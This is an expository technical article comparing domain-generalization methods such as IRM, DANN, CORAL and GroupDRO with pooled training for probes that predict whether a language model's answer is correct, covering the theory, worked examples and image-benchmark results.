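# Domain-generalization methods versus pooled training for predicting whether a language model's answer is correct

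## What correctness predictors do and the two ways to make them transfer

A correctness predictor is a model that outputs the probability that a language model's answer to a question is, or will be, correct. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a good predictor would let a developer withhold a doubtful answer, have a person check it, or have the model try again. Many predictors use the language model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word).

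Suppose a developer asks a language model a few thousand trivia questions, grades the answers, and trains a small classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states. The classifier does well on new trivia questions but may fail on biology or arithmetic. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) tested this kind of transfer across seven question datasets. Its classifiers carried over fairly well from one set of factual questions to another, but mostly failed between factual questions and biology (BioASQ) or mathematics (SVAMP, which is simple arithmetic, and GSM8K, which has harder word problems).

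The developer has two obvious remedies. She can grade answers from many more datasets, merge them and train as before. Or she can record which dataset each answer came from and choose a training method that uses this information to favour signals that hold in every dataset. Researchers in other fields, especially image recognition, have worked on methods of the second kind for more than a decade. Few researchers have compared the two remedies directly for correctness predictors.

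### Building a predictor

Building a correctness predictor starts with having the language model answer every question in a dataset and grading each answer as right or wrong. Azizian and colleagues used another language model as the judge and gave it the reference answer. For trivia, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) compared text strings in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Code can be graded by running it against its tests.

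These choices determine what the predictor learns, and they differ even between papers that use the same terms, such as "truthfulness" and "hallucination". Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, count an answer as truthful if the model says it does not know. For many of their wrong answers, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, picked wrong options at random in multiple-choice datasets or had GPT-4-turbo write convincing false answers for several other datasets. A classifier trained on such data learns to spot false text that the language model reads, which may not be the same as spotting the model's own mistakes.

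Next the developer chooses a token and a layer and stores the hidden state there for each answer. The last token is the usual choice, because in these models its hidden state can include information from all the tokens before it. In their main experiments, Azizian and colleagues stored a vector of 3,584 numbers from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, at the token that ends the answer. Liu and colleagues instead recorded the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They fitted a preliminary classifier to each of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA2-7b-chat and joined the outputs of the heads that did best on validation data.

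The last step is to fit the classifier. A small classifier trained on hidden states while the language model itself stays fixed is called a probe, and the commonest kind is logistic regression. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the answer is correct and $-1$ if it is wrong. Logistic regression gives answer $i$ the score $s_i=b+\theta\cdot h_i$, where $\theta$ is a vector of weights and $b$ a constant, and it chooses the $\theta$ and $b$ that make this quantity as small as possible:

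$$\frac{\ln(1+\exp(-y_1 s_1))+\dots+\ln(1+\exp(-y_N s_N))}{N}+\lambda\,(\theta\cdot\theta).$$

Here $N$ is the number of graded answers, and $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score $s$ into a probability. A score of 3 means a probability of about 0.95. The loss is then 0.05 if the answer is correct and 3.05 if it is wrong, so confident errors dominate the sum. For a score of zero, the loss is 0.69 either way. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes large weights, which matters when the vector has thousands of entries and the dataset may have only a few thousand answers. Together, $\theta$ and $b$ define a flat surface in the space of hidden states that separates answers predicted to be correct from those predicted to be wrong. No term in the formula depends on which dataset an answer came from.

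### Before the answer or after it

A predictor can make its estimate at two moments. The first is before the language model has written anything, when only the question is available. Kadavath and colleagues call the estimated quantity at this point P(IK), for the probability that "I know". It is the chance that the model will answer the question correctly when it samples an answer at its ordinary level of randomness.

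To create training labels, they had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know", so the classifier learned to predict how often the model would answer correctly. The classifier was an extra output attached to the model and read at the question's last token. They trained the entire language model along with it, so by the definition above it is a correctness predictor but not a probe. They then trained on trivia alone and tested on arithmetic, code and story completion, in one of the earliest transfer tests of the kind described here.

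P(IK) measures success, which is only a proxy for knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite (non-prime) integer between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked integers at random. They also concede that a P(IK) classifier might learn how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what the particular model can do. A predictor can also use cruder cues, such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, before a model writes any code, whether the code will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicts the outcome better than chance, so the study also removes the linear effect of length from every dimension of the hidden state. Cues like length and difficulty may explain why a predictor fails to transfer, because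 what counts as a long or hard question changes from one dataset to the next.

After the model has answered, the predictor can use the answer as well. Kadavath and colleagues show the language model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and call the probability the model assigns to its being correct P(True). A probe can also predict correctness from hidden states. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), the model reads a programming problem and a candidate program, along with a prompt asking for a verdict on the program. A logistic regression takes the hidden state at the prompt's last token as input. The study fits separate probes for whether the program is correct and for whether the model's verdict on it is correct. When the model rightly rejects a broken program, the label is "no" for the first probe and "yes" for the second, so the same example can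 push the two probes in opposite directions during training.

### SAPLMA, the usual baseline

Many later papers compare their methods with SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. SAPLMA feeds the hidden state of one layer into a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a final unit that outputs a probability. Azaria and Mitchell trained the network for five passes over the data and did not tune the settings. They used two language models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, whose hidden states each contain 4,096 numbers. The network has about 1.1 million weights for inputs of that size, while a logistic regression would have 4,097. Azizian and colleagues cite several later studies in which logistic regression did about as well.

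SAPLMA was originally developed to classify statements, rather than answers, as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built most of them from tables, using the correct value for true sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another row for false ones. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, rotating the held-out topic, so that it could not succeed just by learning what true sentences about the test topic look like. They also tested it on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b generated and three people fact-checked.

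The name SAPLMA now covers several slightly different baselines. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tries six layers and keeps the best one for each model, while *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) has separate versions for the middle, upper-middle and final layers. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, train SAPLMA on graded answers to questions, and Deng and colleagues train it on answers from several language models at once. SAPLMA's score in one study is therefore a poor guide to its score in another.

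### Domains, pooling and held-out tests

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines a domain as data drawn from one joint distribution over inputs and labels. Here the input is a hidden state and the label is whether the answer was right. Each of Azaria and Mitchell's topics, for example, is a domain. In most work on correctness predictors, a domain is one question dataset or task. Deng and colleagues instead treat each language model as a domain and aim for a predictor that works on models it was not trained on. Source domains are used for training, and held-out domains are kept for testing.

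Pooled training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), merges the source domains and minimizes average loss, ignoring which domain each example came from. For a probe, this means using the logistic-regression formula above with $N$ as the total number of answers across all datasets. Without a cap, a dataset with 50,000 answers will far outweigh one with 500. Liu and colleagues, who pooled more than 40 datasets, took at most 800 training examples from each.

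The standard way to measure transfer is the leave-one-domain-out test, which trains a predictor on all domains but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. The test is harder when the remaining domains are less like the one left out. For example, leaving out all mathematics is a much harder test than leaving out Natural Questions while keeping TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues group their datasets into tasks, such as summarization or answering short questions from memory, and run two versions of the test. Their "cross-domain" version trains on other datasets from the same task as the test dataset, while their "cross-task" version leaves out the whole task. Deng and colleagues likewise hold out whole families of language models, so a predictor tested on one Llama model has not been trained on data from any other Llama model.

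Domains also differ in base rate, the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a language model answers 80% of trivia questions and 30% of mathematics problems correctly. A predictor trained on both can reduce its average loss substantially just by detecting mathematics problems and giving their answers lower scores. This doesn't help it identify which mathematics answers are wrong, and it could shift scores unpredictably in a new domain.

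The usual measure of success, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, then five of the six pairs are in the right order (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 0.83. Halving every score would leave it at 0.83, because AUROC measures only ranking. A predictor can therefore have a high AUROC while its probabilities are far off. Recognizing the domain also doesn't improve AUROC within a single held-out domain, since raising or lowering every score equally doesn't change their order.

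### Methods that use domain labels

Domain generalization uses several source domains to improve performance on an unseen one, without any data from the unseen one. In domain adaptation, the developer does have data from the target domain, usually unlabelled. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes the two in this way. Developers of correctness predictors can easily do adaptation without noticing, because hidden states take almost no effort to collect. For example, a developer who runs her language model on a thousand ungraded biology questions and uses the average hidden state to re-centre her probe is doing adaptation. That may well be sensible, but its success would be little evidence of how the probe would do on a subject nobody had thought of.

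Domain-generalization methods come in several families. Invariance penalties, of which invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the best known, push the predictor toward features for which the same classifier is best in every source domain. Adversarial training, as in domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), trains a second network to identify an example's domain from its features, while the predictor learns features that make this difficult. Distribution matching makes feature statistics, such as means and covariances, more similar across domains. Worst-group training gives extra weight to the domains where the predictor's errors are currently largest. Meta-learning repeatedly holds out one source domain and favours updates on the others that also improve the predictor on the held-out domain.

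Some methods built for transfer use no domain labels. Yao and colleagues remove the part of each answer's hidden state that points in the same direction as the question's, then train on pooled data from three datasets. This changes the classifier's input but not the pooled training. Other proposals change several things at once. Deng and colleagues' full system outperforms SAPLMA, but it combines a new network design with meta-learning, so isolating the contribution of meta-learning requires a comparison with the same network trained without it. A fair test uses the same hidden states and classifier for every method, and excludes the unseen domain from both training and the choice of settings. It measures whether a method that uses domain labels predicts correctness on that domain better than pooling does, given the same graded answers from the same source domains.

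## What theory says about when invariance can beat pooling

Hidden states may contain some cues that accompany correct answers in every dataset and others that do so only in some datasets. Pooled training uses whichever cues fit the merged data best. Theorists have worked out, mostly for simplified data, when domain labels help a training method avoid the unreliable cues. They found that invariance has an advantage only under fairly narrow conditions, which probes on hidden states may not meet.

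### What each method minimizes

Let $R_e(f)$ be the average logistic loss of a predictor $f$ on source domain $e$. With $E$ sources of equal size, pooled training minimizes

$$R_1(f)+\dots+R_E(f).$$

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) minimizes the largest domain loss instead of the sum of the domain losses. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) shows that, under technical conditions, a GroupDRO solution is also a stationary point of some weighted sum of the domain losses. The logistic regression loss is convex, so any such stationary point is a global minimum, and GroupDRO therefore amounts to pooling with different weights on the datasets.

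Invariant risk minimization (IRM) minimizes the pooled loss under a constraint: if a developer kept the predictor's features and refitted its classifier on any single source, she would get the same classifier back. This nested problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues also give a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_{e}\left[R_e(f)+\kappa\,g_e^2\right],\qquad g_e=\frac{d}{ds}R_e(s\cdot f)\ \text{ at } s=1.$$

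The number $s$ multiplies all of the predictor's scores, so $g_e$ is zero when scaling the scores slightly up or down would not lower the loss on domain $e$. Setting $\kappa$ to zero gives pooled training, and larger values enforce the constraint more strictly.

For domain-adversarial training (DANN), write $\Phi$ for the features, $w$ for the classifier and $D$ for the second network, which tries to name each example's domain. The objective is

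$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{D}\ \left[\sum_e R_e(w,\Phi)-\kappa\,L(D,\Phi)\right],$$

where $L$ is the second network's loss at naming the domain. $D$ is trained to make $L$ small and $\Phi$ to make it large. If even a good second network can only guess, the features have nearly the same distribution in every source. CORAL (correlation alignment) pursues a similar goal without a second network. It adds a penalty for differences between the feature covariance matrices $C_e$:

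$$\sum_e R_e(w,\Phi)+\kappa\sum_{e<e'}\lVert C_e-C_{e'}\rVert^2,$$

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of squared entries. Some implementations penalize differences in means as well.

DANN and CORAL compare the features themselves across domains and ignore whether the answers were right. IRM compares how the features relate to correctness.

### A cue that holds in the sources and then reverses

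Suppose a predictor may use only one of two yes-or-no cues. Half the answers in each dataset are correct, and each cue errs equally often on right and wrong answers. The stable cue agrees with correctness 75% of the time in every dataset. The unstable cue agrees 90% of the time in one training dataset, 80% in another of the same size, and 10% in an unseen domain. The unstable cue might be answer length, if short answers were usually right in both training datasets and usually wrong in the new domain.

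Pooled training relies on the unstable cue because it averages 85% accuracy across the two sources, compared with 75% for the stable cue. The resulting classifier is right 10% of the time in the new domain. GroupDRO makes the same mistake, because the unstable cue is still 80% accurate in its worst source. IRM avoids the mistake by requiring a single classifier to be optimal in both sources. With the stable cue, the best probability to assign to the indicated label is 0.75 in both. With the unstable cue, it is 0.9 in one source and 0.8 in the other, so no single classifier using that cue is optimal in both.

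IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, also chooses the stable cue, but only when the penalty weight $\kappa$ is about 20 or more. The penalty must be this strong because the average loss is about 0.42 with the unstable cue and 0.56 with the stable one. A developer who set $\kappa$ by checking accuracy on fresh answers from the two sources would choose zero, because the unstable cue is more accurate on those sources.

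Matching the distribution of the chosen cue doesn't help either. Both cues are "yes" half the time in every dataset, so DANN's second network can't use either one alone to predict which dataset an example came from.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on Colored MNIST, where a network classifies images of handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9). They flipped a quarter of the labels, so that a digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. Pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey images, which could not use colour, reached 73.0% on the test domain. IRM therefore achieved most of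 the test accuracy possible without colour, but its inventors had designed the problem so that the link between shape and label stayed the same across domains while the link between colour and label changed.

A developer could also collect a third dataset, the same size as the other two. The result depends on how the unstable cue behaves there.

| Unstable cue's agreement in the third source | Its pooled accuracy | Its worst source | Pooling picks | GroupDRO picks | IRM picks |
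|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No third source | 85% | 80% | unstable | unstable | stable |
| 85% | 85% | 80% | unstable | unstable | stable |
| 60% | 77% | 60% | unstable | stable | stable |
| 20% | 63% | 20% | stable | stable | stable |

If agreement in the third source is 20%, pooling picks the stable cue without any domain labels. If agreement is 85%, the third source adds just as many graded answers but doesn't change which cue pooling picks. GroupDRO does better than pooling only if agreement in the third source is between 55% and 75%, which is low enough to make that source the worst case but too high to pull the average below 75%.

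Pooling the first two sources would still fail if the predictor could use both cues. If the cues err independently, logistic regression on those sources gives the stable cue a weight of about 1.10 and the unstable cue about 1.73, so the prediction follows the unstable cue whenever they disagree. Adding the source at 20% cuts the unstable cue's weight to about 0.55, and the prediction then follows the stable cue.

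The example contains only the kind of shift that suits IRM. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes correlation shift, where a familiar cue changes its relation to the label, from diversity shift, where the new domain has values of a cue that never appeared in training. Citing earlier work, the paper reports that IRM is effective for correlation shift but fails for diversity shift. A move from trivia to mathematics could easily involve both.

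### When no single predictor is best everywhere

Pooling has alternatives besides invariance. Someone who knew that the unstable cue had reversed in the unseen domain above could invert it and be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the stable cue.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, analyse predictors that receive some description of the domain along with each example. They show that if one classifier is optimal in every domain, the description cannot lower the best achievable error, and pooling is enough. They offer this as the reason pooling has been so hard to beat on standard image benchmarks, where a picture of a dog should be labelled "dog" whether it is a photograph or a sketch.

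Their condition also holds when the domains' inputs never overlap. For example, hidden states for trivia and arithmetic might occupy separate regions, so a flexible enough classifier could learn a different rule for each. Pooling would then be optimal for those two domains, but the classifier might still predict poorly on a new dataset whose hidden states fall in a third region.

The opposite case is posterior drift, where the best prediction for the same input differs between domains. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the accuracy that pooling then loses. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap, over all inputs and domain descriptions, between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the best prediction differs between two descriptions drawn at random for the same input. The best predictor that uses the domain description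 has an error rate at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$ lower than the best predictor that doesn't.

For example, suppose two kinds of dataset are equally common and share the same hidden states. For 30% of these hidden states, an answer is 80% likely to be correct in one kind of dataset and 20% likely in the other. For the rest, the same outcome is at least 80% likely in both kinds. Then $\gamma$ is 0.6, $\epsilon$ is 0.15 and the guaranteed gain is 4.5 percentage points. The actual gain is 9 points, because pooling does no better than chance on the 30%.

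One of their tests used sentences that different people had rated for sentiment on a five-point scale, and treated each rater as a domain. Pooled training reached 49.1% accuracy, and IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL did no better. Adding the rater's demographic profile to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%. For a correctness predictor, the counterpart of that profile might be a sentence describing the dataset or a batch of ungraded hidden states from the new dataset, though using the hidden states would be domain adaptation as defined earlier. Where posterior drift is the main problem, an invariance penalty doesn't address it, because it still requires one rule for every domain.

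### Why different base rates limit feature matching

Suppose a language model answers 90% of questions correctly in one source dataset and 30% in another, and DANN makes the distribution of features identical in both. Any predictor that uses only those features must then label the same share $q$ of answers "correct" in both datasets. Its error rate is at least $|0.9-q|$ in the first dataset and $|q-0.3|$ in the second, because the error rate can't be smaller than the gap between the share of answers labelled correct and the share that are correct. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.6, whatever $q$ is.

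With $q=0.6$, the predictor is wrong on at least 30% of each dataset. With $q=0.9$, it could be perfect on the first dataset but would be wrong on at least 60% of the second. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, a paper about fairness between groups of people. If a predictor gives positive labels to two groups at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups sum to at least the difference between their base rates.

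Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, had proved a related limit for a source and a target domain. Their limit uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is looser, requiring the two error rates to sum to at least about 0.15 when the base rates are 90% and 30%. But it also covers imperfect matching, which is what training usually achieves, and it weakens as the features in the two domains become easier to tell apart.

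Zhao and colleagues also show that matching can do harm when base rates are equal. In their example, inputs lie between −1 and 0 in one domain and between 1 and 2 in the other. Positive examples fill the upper half of the first interval and the lower half of the second, so the rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both. Shifting the two intervals so that they overlap matches the features exactly, but it places each domain's positives over the other's negatives, so the error rates of any predictor that uses the matched features sum to 1 across the two domains.

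In their experiments, DANN adapted a digit classifier between datasets in which the ten digits occurred at different frequencies. Accuracy on the target dataset rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the source dataset kept rising.

The 0.6 limit applies to error rates under one shared threshold, not to AUROC. Suppose the feature is an answer's percentile within its own dataset, with every correct answer ranked above every wrong one. The feature then has the same distribution in both datasets, and AUROC is 1 in each. But the threshold that separates correct from wrong answers is the 10th percentile in the first dataset and the 70th in the second. With any single threshold between those two, the datasets' error rates sum to 0.6, which equals the limit.

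Calibration fails too, because an answer at the 50th percentile is certainly correct in the first dataset and certainly wrong in the second. Calibrated scores would have to average 0.9 in the first dataset and 0.3 in the second, but scores computed from matched features must have the same average in both. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves this conflict for risk scores in general. Matching may therefore do no harm if a developer only needs to rank answers within one dataset, but it may do a lot of harm if the developer wants to withhold every answer below a fixed probability. Matching can also ruin the ranking, because features that are the same constant for every answer match perfectly but contain no information.

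### Matching within each class

The usual fix is to match correct answers with correct answers across domains, and wrong answers with wrong answers, without matching their proportions. One example is *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), which describes ordinary matching as fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ. Matching within classes removes the 0.6 limit, because a perfect predictor scores every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, so its scores already match within each class, whatever the base rates. The developer can also do this easily for the source domains, where the answers have been graded.

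Matching within classes would also solve the two-cue example. Among correct answers, the unstable cue is "yes" 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, so matching penalizes that cue but not the stable one. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that such methods could in principle do as well as IRM on Colored MNIST, but add that they would fail if the mix of digits within a class changed between domains. For correctness predictors, the corresponding risk is that correct answers are mostly easy recall in one dataset and mostly long derivations in another.

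Calibration remains a problem even if matching succeeds. Suppose the predictor accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones in both datasets. About 97% of accepted answers are correct in the dataset with a 90% base rate, but only 63% in the one with a 30% base rate. Zhao and Gordon cite earlier proofs that an imperfect predictor cannot both be calibrated and have equal rates of each type of error across datasets with different base rates.

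Differing base rates also cause a problem for IRM. Even if a cue has the same distribution within each class in both datasets, the best prediction from it depends on the base rate. On the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses, a base rate of 90% contributes 2.20 and one of 30% contributes −0.85, so the best constant term differs by about 3 between datasets with those rates. Strict IRM would therefore reject the cue, even though it ranks answers equally well in both.

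The features would satisfy IRM's condition only if they also explained why one dataset is harder, so that a given hidden state meant the same chance of being correct in every dataset. The right invariance condition therefore depends on why the base rates differ, which a developer may not know in advance.

### How many datasets IRM needs

Even when a stable rule exists, data from a few source domains may not be enough to identify it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study data with two groups of features. Invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, while the relation between environmental features and the label varies. Both are normally distributed around an average that depends on the label. The method receives a linear mixture of the two groups and has to learn which part to keep.

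Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, linear IRM finds the ideal invariant predictor if the number of source domains is greater than $d_e$, the number of environmental dimensions. With $d_e$ sources or fewer, another solution satisfies IRM's constraint but uses environmental features. It has lower loss on the sources than the ideal predictor, so IRM selects it instead.

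For example, two environmental features with equal, independent noise might average 3 and 1 for correct answers in one source, and 1 and 3 in another, with the signs reversed for wrong answers. Each feature is unstable, but their sum averages 4 for correct answers in both sources, and the best classifier based on it is the same in both. The sum therefore passes IRM's test, even though it could average −4 for correct answers in the next domain. Each new source rules out roughly one direction in the feature space. Here, a third source with averages of 2 and 0 would rule out the sum, which averages 2 there, and no other combination of the two features passes the test in all three sources.

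The number of datasets a developer needs depends only on the number of environmental dimensions. The hidden states in the studies described earlier have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. If most of these varied in their relation to correctness, a developer would need thousands of datasets, and Liu and colleagues' large collection has just over 40. If only ten did, eleven datasets would be enough. How many environmental dimensions a real model's hidden states have is an empirical question.

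A theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues also requires the number of domains to grow with the number of dimensions. They call it pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. But the practical methods can fail even with enough domains. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs problems with two binary features in which two domains are enough to identify the invariant predictor, yet a simplified form of IRM still fails because it treats some non-invariant predictors as invariant.

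The results are worse with non-linear features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data and has a tiny IRMv1 penalty, but behaves like the pooled solution on almost every example from a sufficiently different domain. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed in that domain, the predictor does much worse than chance. Their constructions assume unlimited data, so more graded answers from the same datasets would not fix these failures. They also assume the same base rate in every domain, which question datasets clearly violate.

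### Perfect fit and frozen hidden states

With limited data, a probe with thousands of weights can also fit its training answers perfectly. In 3,584 dimensions, a flat surface can separate any 3,585 points into right and wrong however they are labelled, unless the points all lie on one such surface. A few thousand answers may therefore be too few to constrain the probe.

Once a surface separates the correct training answers from the incorrect ones, multiplying all the weights by a large number drives the loss on every answer toward zero. The largest domain loss is then also near zero, so GroupDRO has no dataset with a high loss to emphasize. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks toward zero too. If every training answer has a score of 10 in the right direction, each $g_e$ has a size of about 0.0005, and its square is about 0.0000002. Neither method's objective then distinguishes a stable predictor from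 an unstable one.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a stronger result for linear classifiers trained on two domains. They prove that some settings exist in which an invariant classifier fits the training data perfectly, yet any learning rule that always separates the data by some margin will almost certainly return a classifier that is no better than chance in some possible domain. This happens because too many other classifiers fit equally well, and the data do not show which one is invariant. The problem is most severe when one domain has far fewer examples than the other.

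In simulations with 800 examples from one domain and 100 from the other, IRMv1, CORAL and GroupDRO all improved on pooling when there were few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew past about 100, all three methods fitted the training data perfectly and their advantage faded. IRMv1 ended up almost identical to pooling.

They also ran a test that closely resembles probing. They trained logistic regression on random features from a frozen image network, with a penalty meant to equalize one type of error between two groups of images. The penalty worked with few features but stopped working at around 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly.

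Wald and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate classifier on each domain, then learn how to combine their outputs in a second stage, applying the invariance penalty only there. With five datasets, the second stage has five weights to set instead of 3,584, so it cannot fit thousands of answers perfectly. In the image test, this version reduced the gap in errors by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. A simpler precaution is to penalize large weights strongly enough that the probe never fits the training data perfectly.

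Freezing the hidden states also restricts what the methods can change. In image recognition, IRM, DANN and CORAL usually retrain the network that produces the features. A logistic-regression probe has only the weight vector $\theta$ to train. IRM can turn it toward different directions in the hidden state, and GroupDRO can change how much each dataset influences it. DANN and CORAL can match only the final score across datasets, unless the developer adds a trainable layer. A network like SAPLMA has hidden layers they can reshape, but its 1.1 million weights also make it easier to fit the training data perfectly. None of these methods can add information about correctness that is missing from the hidden states.

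Arjovsky and colleagues show that, for a linear probe, IRM's constraint amounts to one equation in $\theta$ for each source. With 40 source datasets, that gives 40 equations in 3,584 unknowns. A large family of probes satisfies all of them, and the pooled loss determines which one is selected.

### A bound that favours regularized pooling

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, approach the problem without assuming that any cue is stable. They treat the source domains as independent random draws from some larger population of domains and ask how far average loss on that population can exceed the training loss. Suppose there are $n$ domains with $m$ examples each, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every predictor $f$ in the class satisfies

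$$L(f)\le \hat L(f)+2\mathcal{R}_{mn}+2\mathcal{R}_{n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the average training loss, $L$ is the expected loss on a new domain, and $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well predictors in the class can fit random labels on $k$ points. Keeping a linear probe's weights small lowers this complexity.

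With 40 datasets of 800 answers each and $\delta=0.05$, the last two terms are about 0.02 and 0.64. Grading ten times as many answers per dataset would shrink the first to less than 0.01 but would not change the second, which only more datasets can reduce. A bound that allows the loss to rise by 0.64 is far too loose to certify a real probe, but it is useful for showing what the risk depends on. The bound also assumes that datasets are drawn at random, so it is optimistic for a developer who trained on whichever datasets were easy to grade.

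The terms in $n$ appear only when the test data come from new domains, so Li and colleagues conclude that a predictor meant for new domains should be simpler than one meant for familiar ones. They recommend pooled training with a penalty on large weights, and they set the penalty's strength by leaving out one source domain at a time. For a correctness probe, this means choosing $\lambda$ in the logistic-regression formula by how well the probe does on source datasets left out of training. Feature-Critic, a meta-learning method, also holds out source domains, but uses them to learn the form of an extra loss.

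They tested the advice with linear classifiers on frozen image features, which is much like probing. On all six image collections, the best penalty for an unseen domain was stronger than the best one for familiar domains. Choosing the penalty using held-out domains instead of held-out examples raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4% on one collection of wildlife photographs and made almost no difference on some others. Li and colleagues also argue that methods such as IRM and CORAL differ from pooling mainly in how complex a predictor they produce. Their evidence is a comparison of small networks in which accuracy tracked measured complexity, with only five random settings per method.

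The bound applies to every predictor in the class, including one trained with IRM, so it doesn't prove that pooling is better. The case for a rival method has to rest on either faster improvement with more domains or a good reason to expect some particular structure in the data. The two-cue example has such a structure, and there the advice fails. The unstable cue is right 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, so it still beats the stable cue's 75% whichever source is held out for testing. The developer would discover the problem only if she had a dataset like the one where the unstable cue is right 20% of the time, and pooling that dataset with the others would already have picked the stable cue.

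## Benchmarks in other fields where pooling was hard to beat

Researchers have compared domain-generalization methods with pooled training on real image, text and speech datasets, and pooled training has usually done about as well. These comparisons are needed because we can't tell from theory alone how often real data has the structure that invariance methods require.

### DomainBed

Before 2020, papers on domain generalization used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, software that runs many methods under the same conditions on seven image collections. Colored MNIST, described earlier, and Rotated MNIST consist of altered handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST has six domains, each with digits rotated by a different angle from 0 to 75 degrees. The other five collections, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra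 Incognita and DomainNet, contain real images. In PACS, the domains are paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. In Terra Incognita, they are wildlife cameras in different places. For each collection, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, trained on the others and averaged the results.

The 2020 preprint covers nine algorithms, including pooled training (ERM), and the version published in 2021 covers fourteen. CORAL had the highest average in both, beating ERM by 67.2% to 67.0% in the preprint and by 67.5% to 66.6% in the published version. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different domains, averaged 67.1% in the preprint.

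Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same tuning budget of 20 random combinations of settings for each held-out domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so their error bars include random variation in both tuning and training. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant. An equal number of trials doesn't guarantee equally good tuning, though, because a method with an extra penalty weight has more combinations to search. Li and colleagues argue that 20 trials and three repetitions were far too few to tune deep networks reliably.

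These are the published averages, in percent, for ERM and some competing methods. Each column uses a different way of choosing the methods' settings.

| Method | Validation on source domains | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Validation on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet (reduces reliance on image style) | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
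| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| MLDG (meta-learning) | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| GroupDRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

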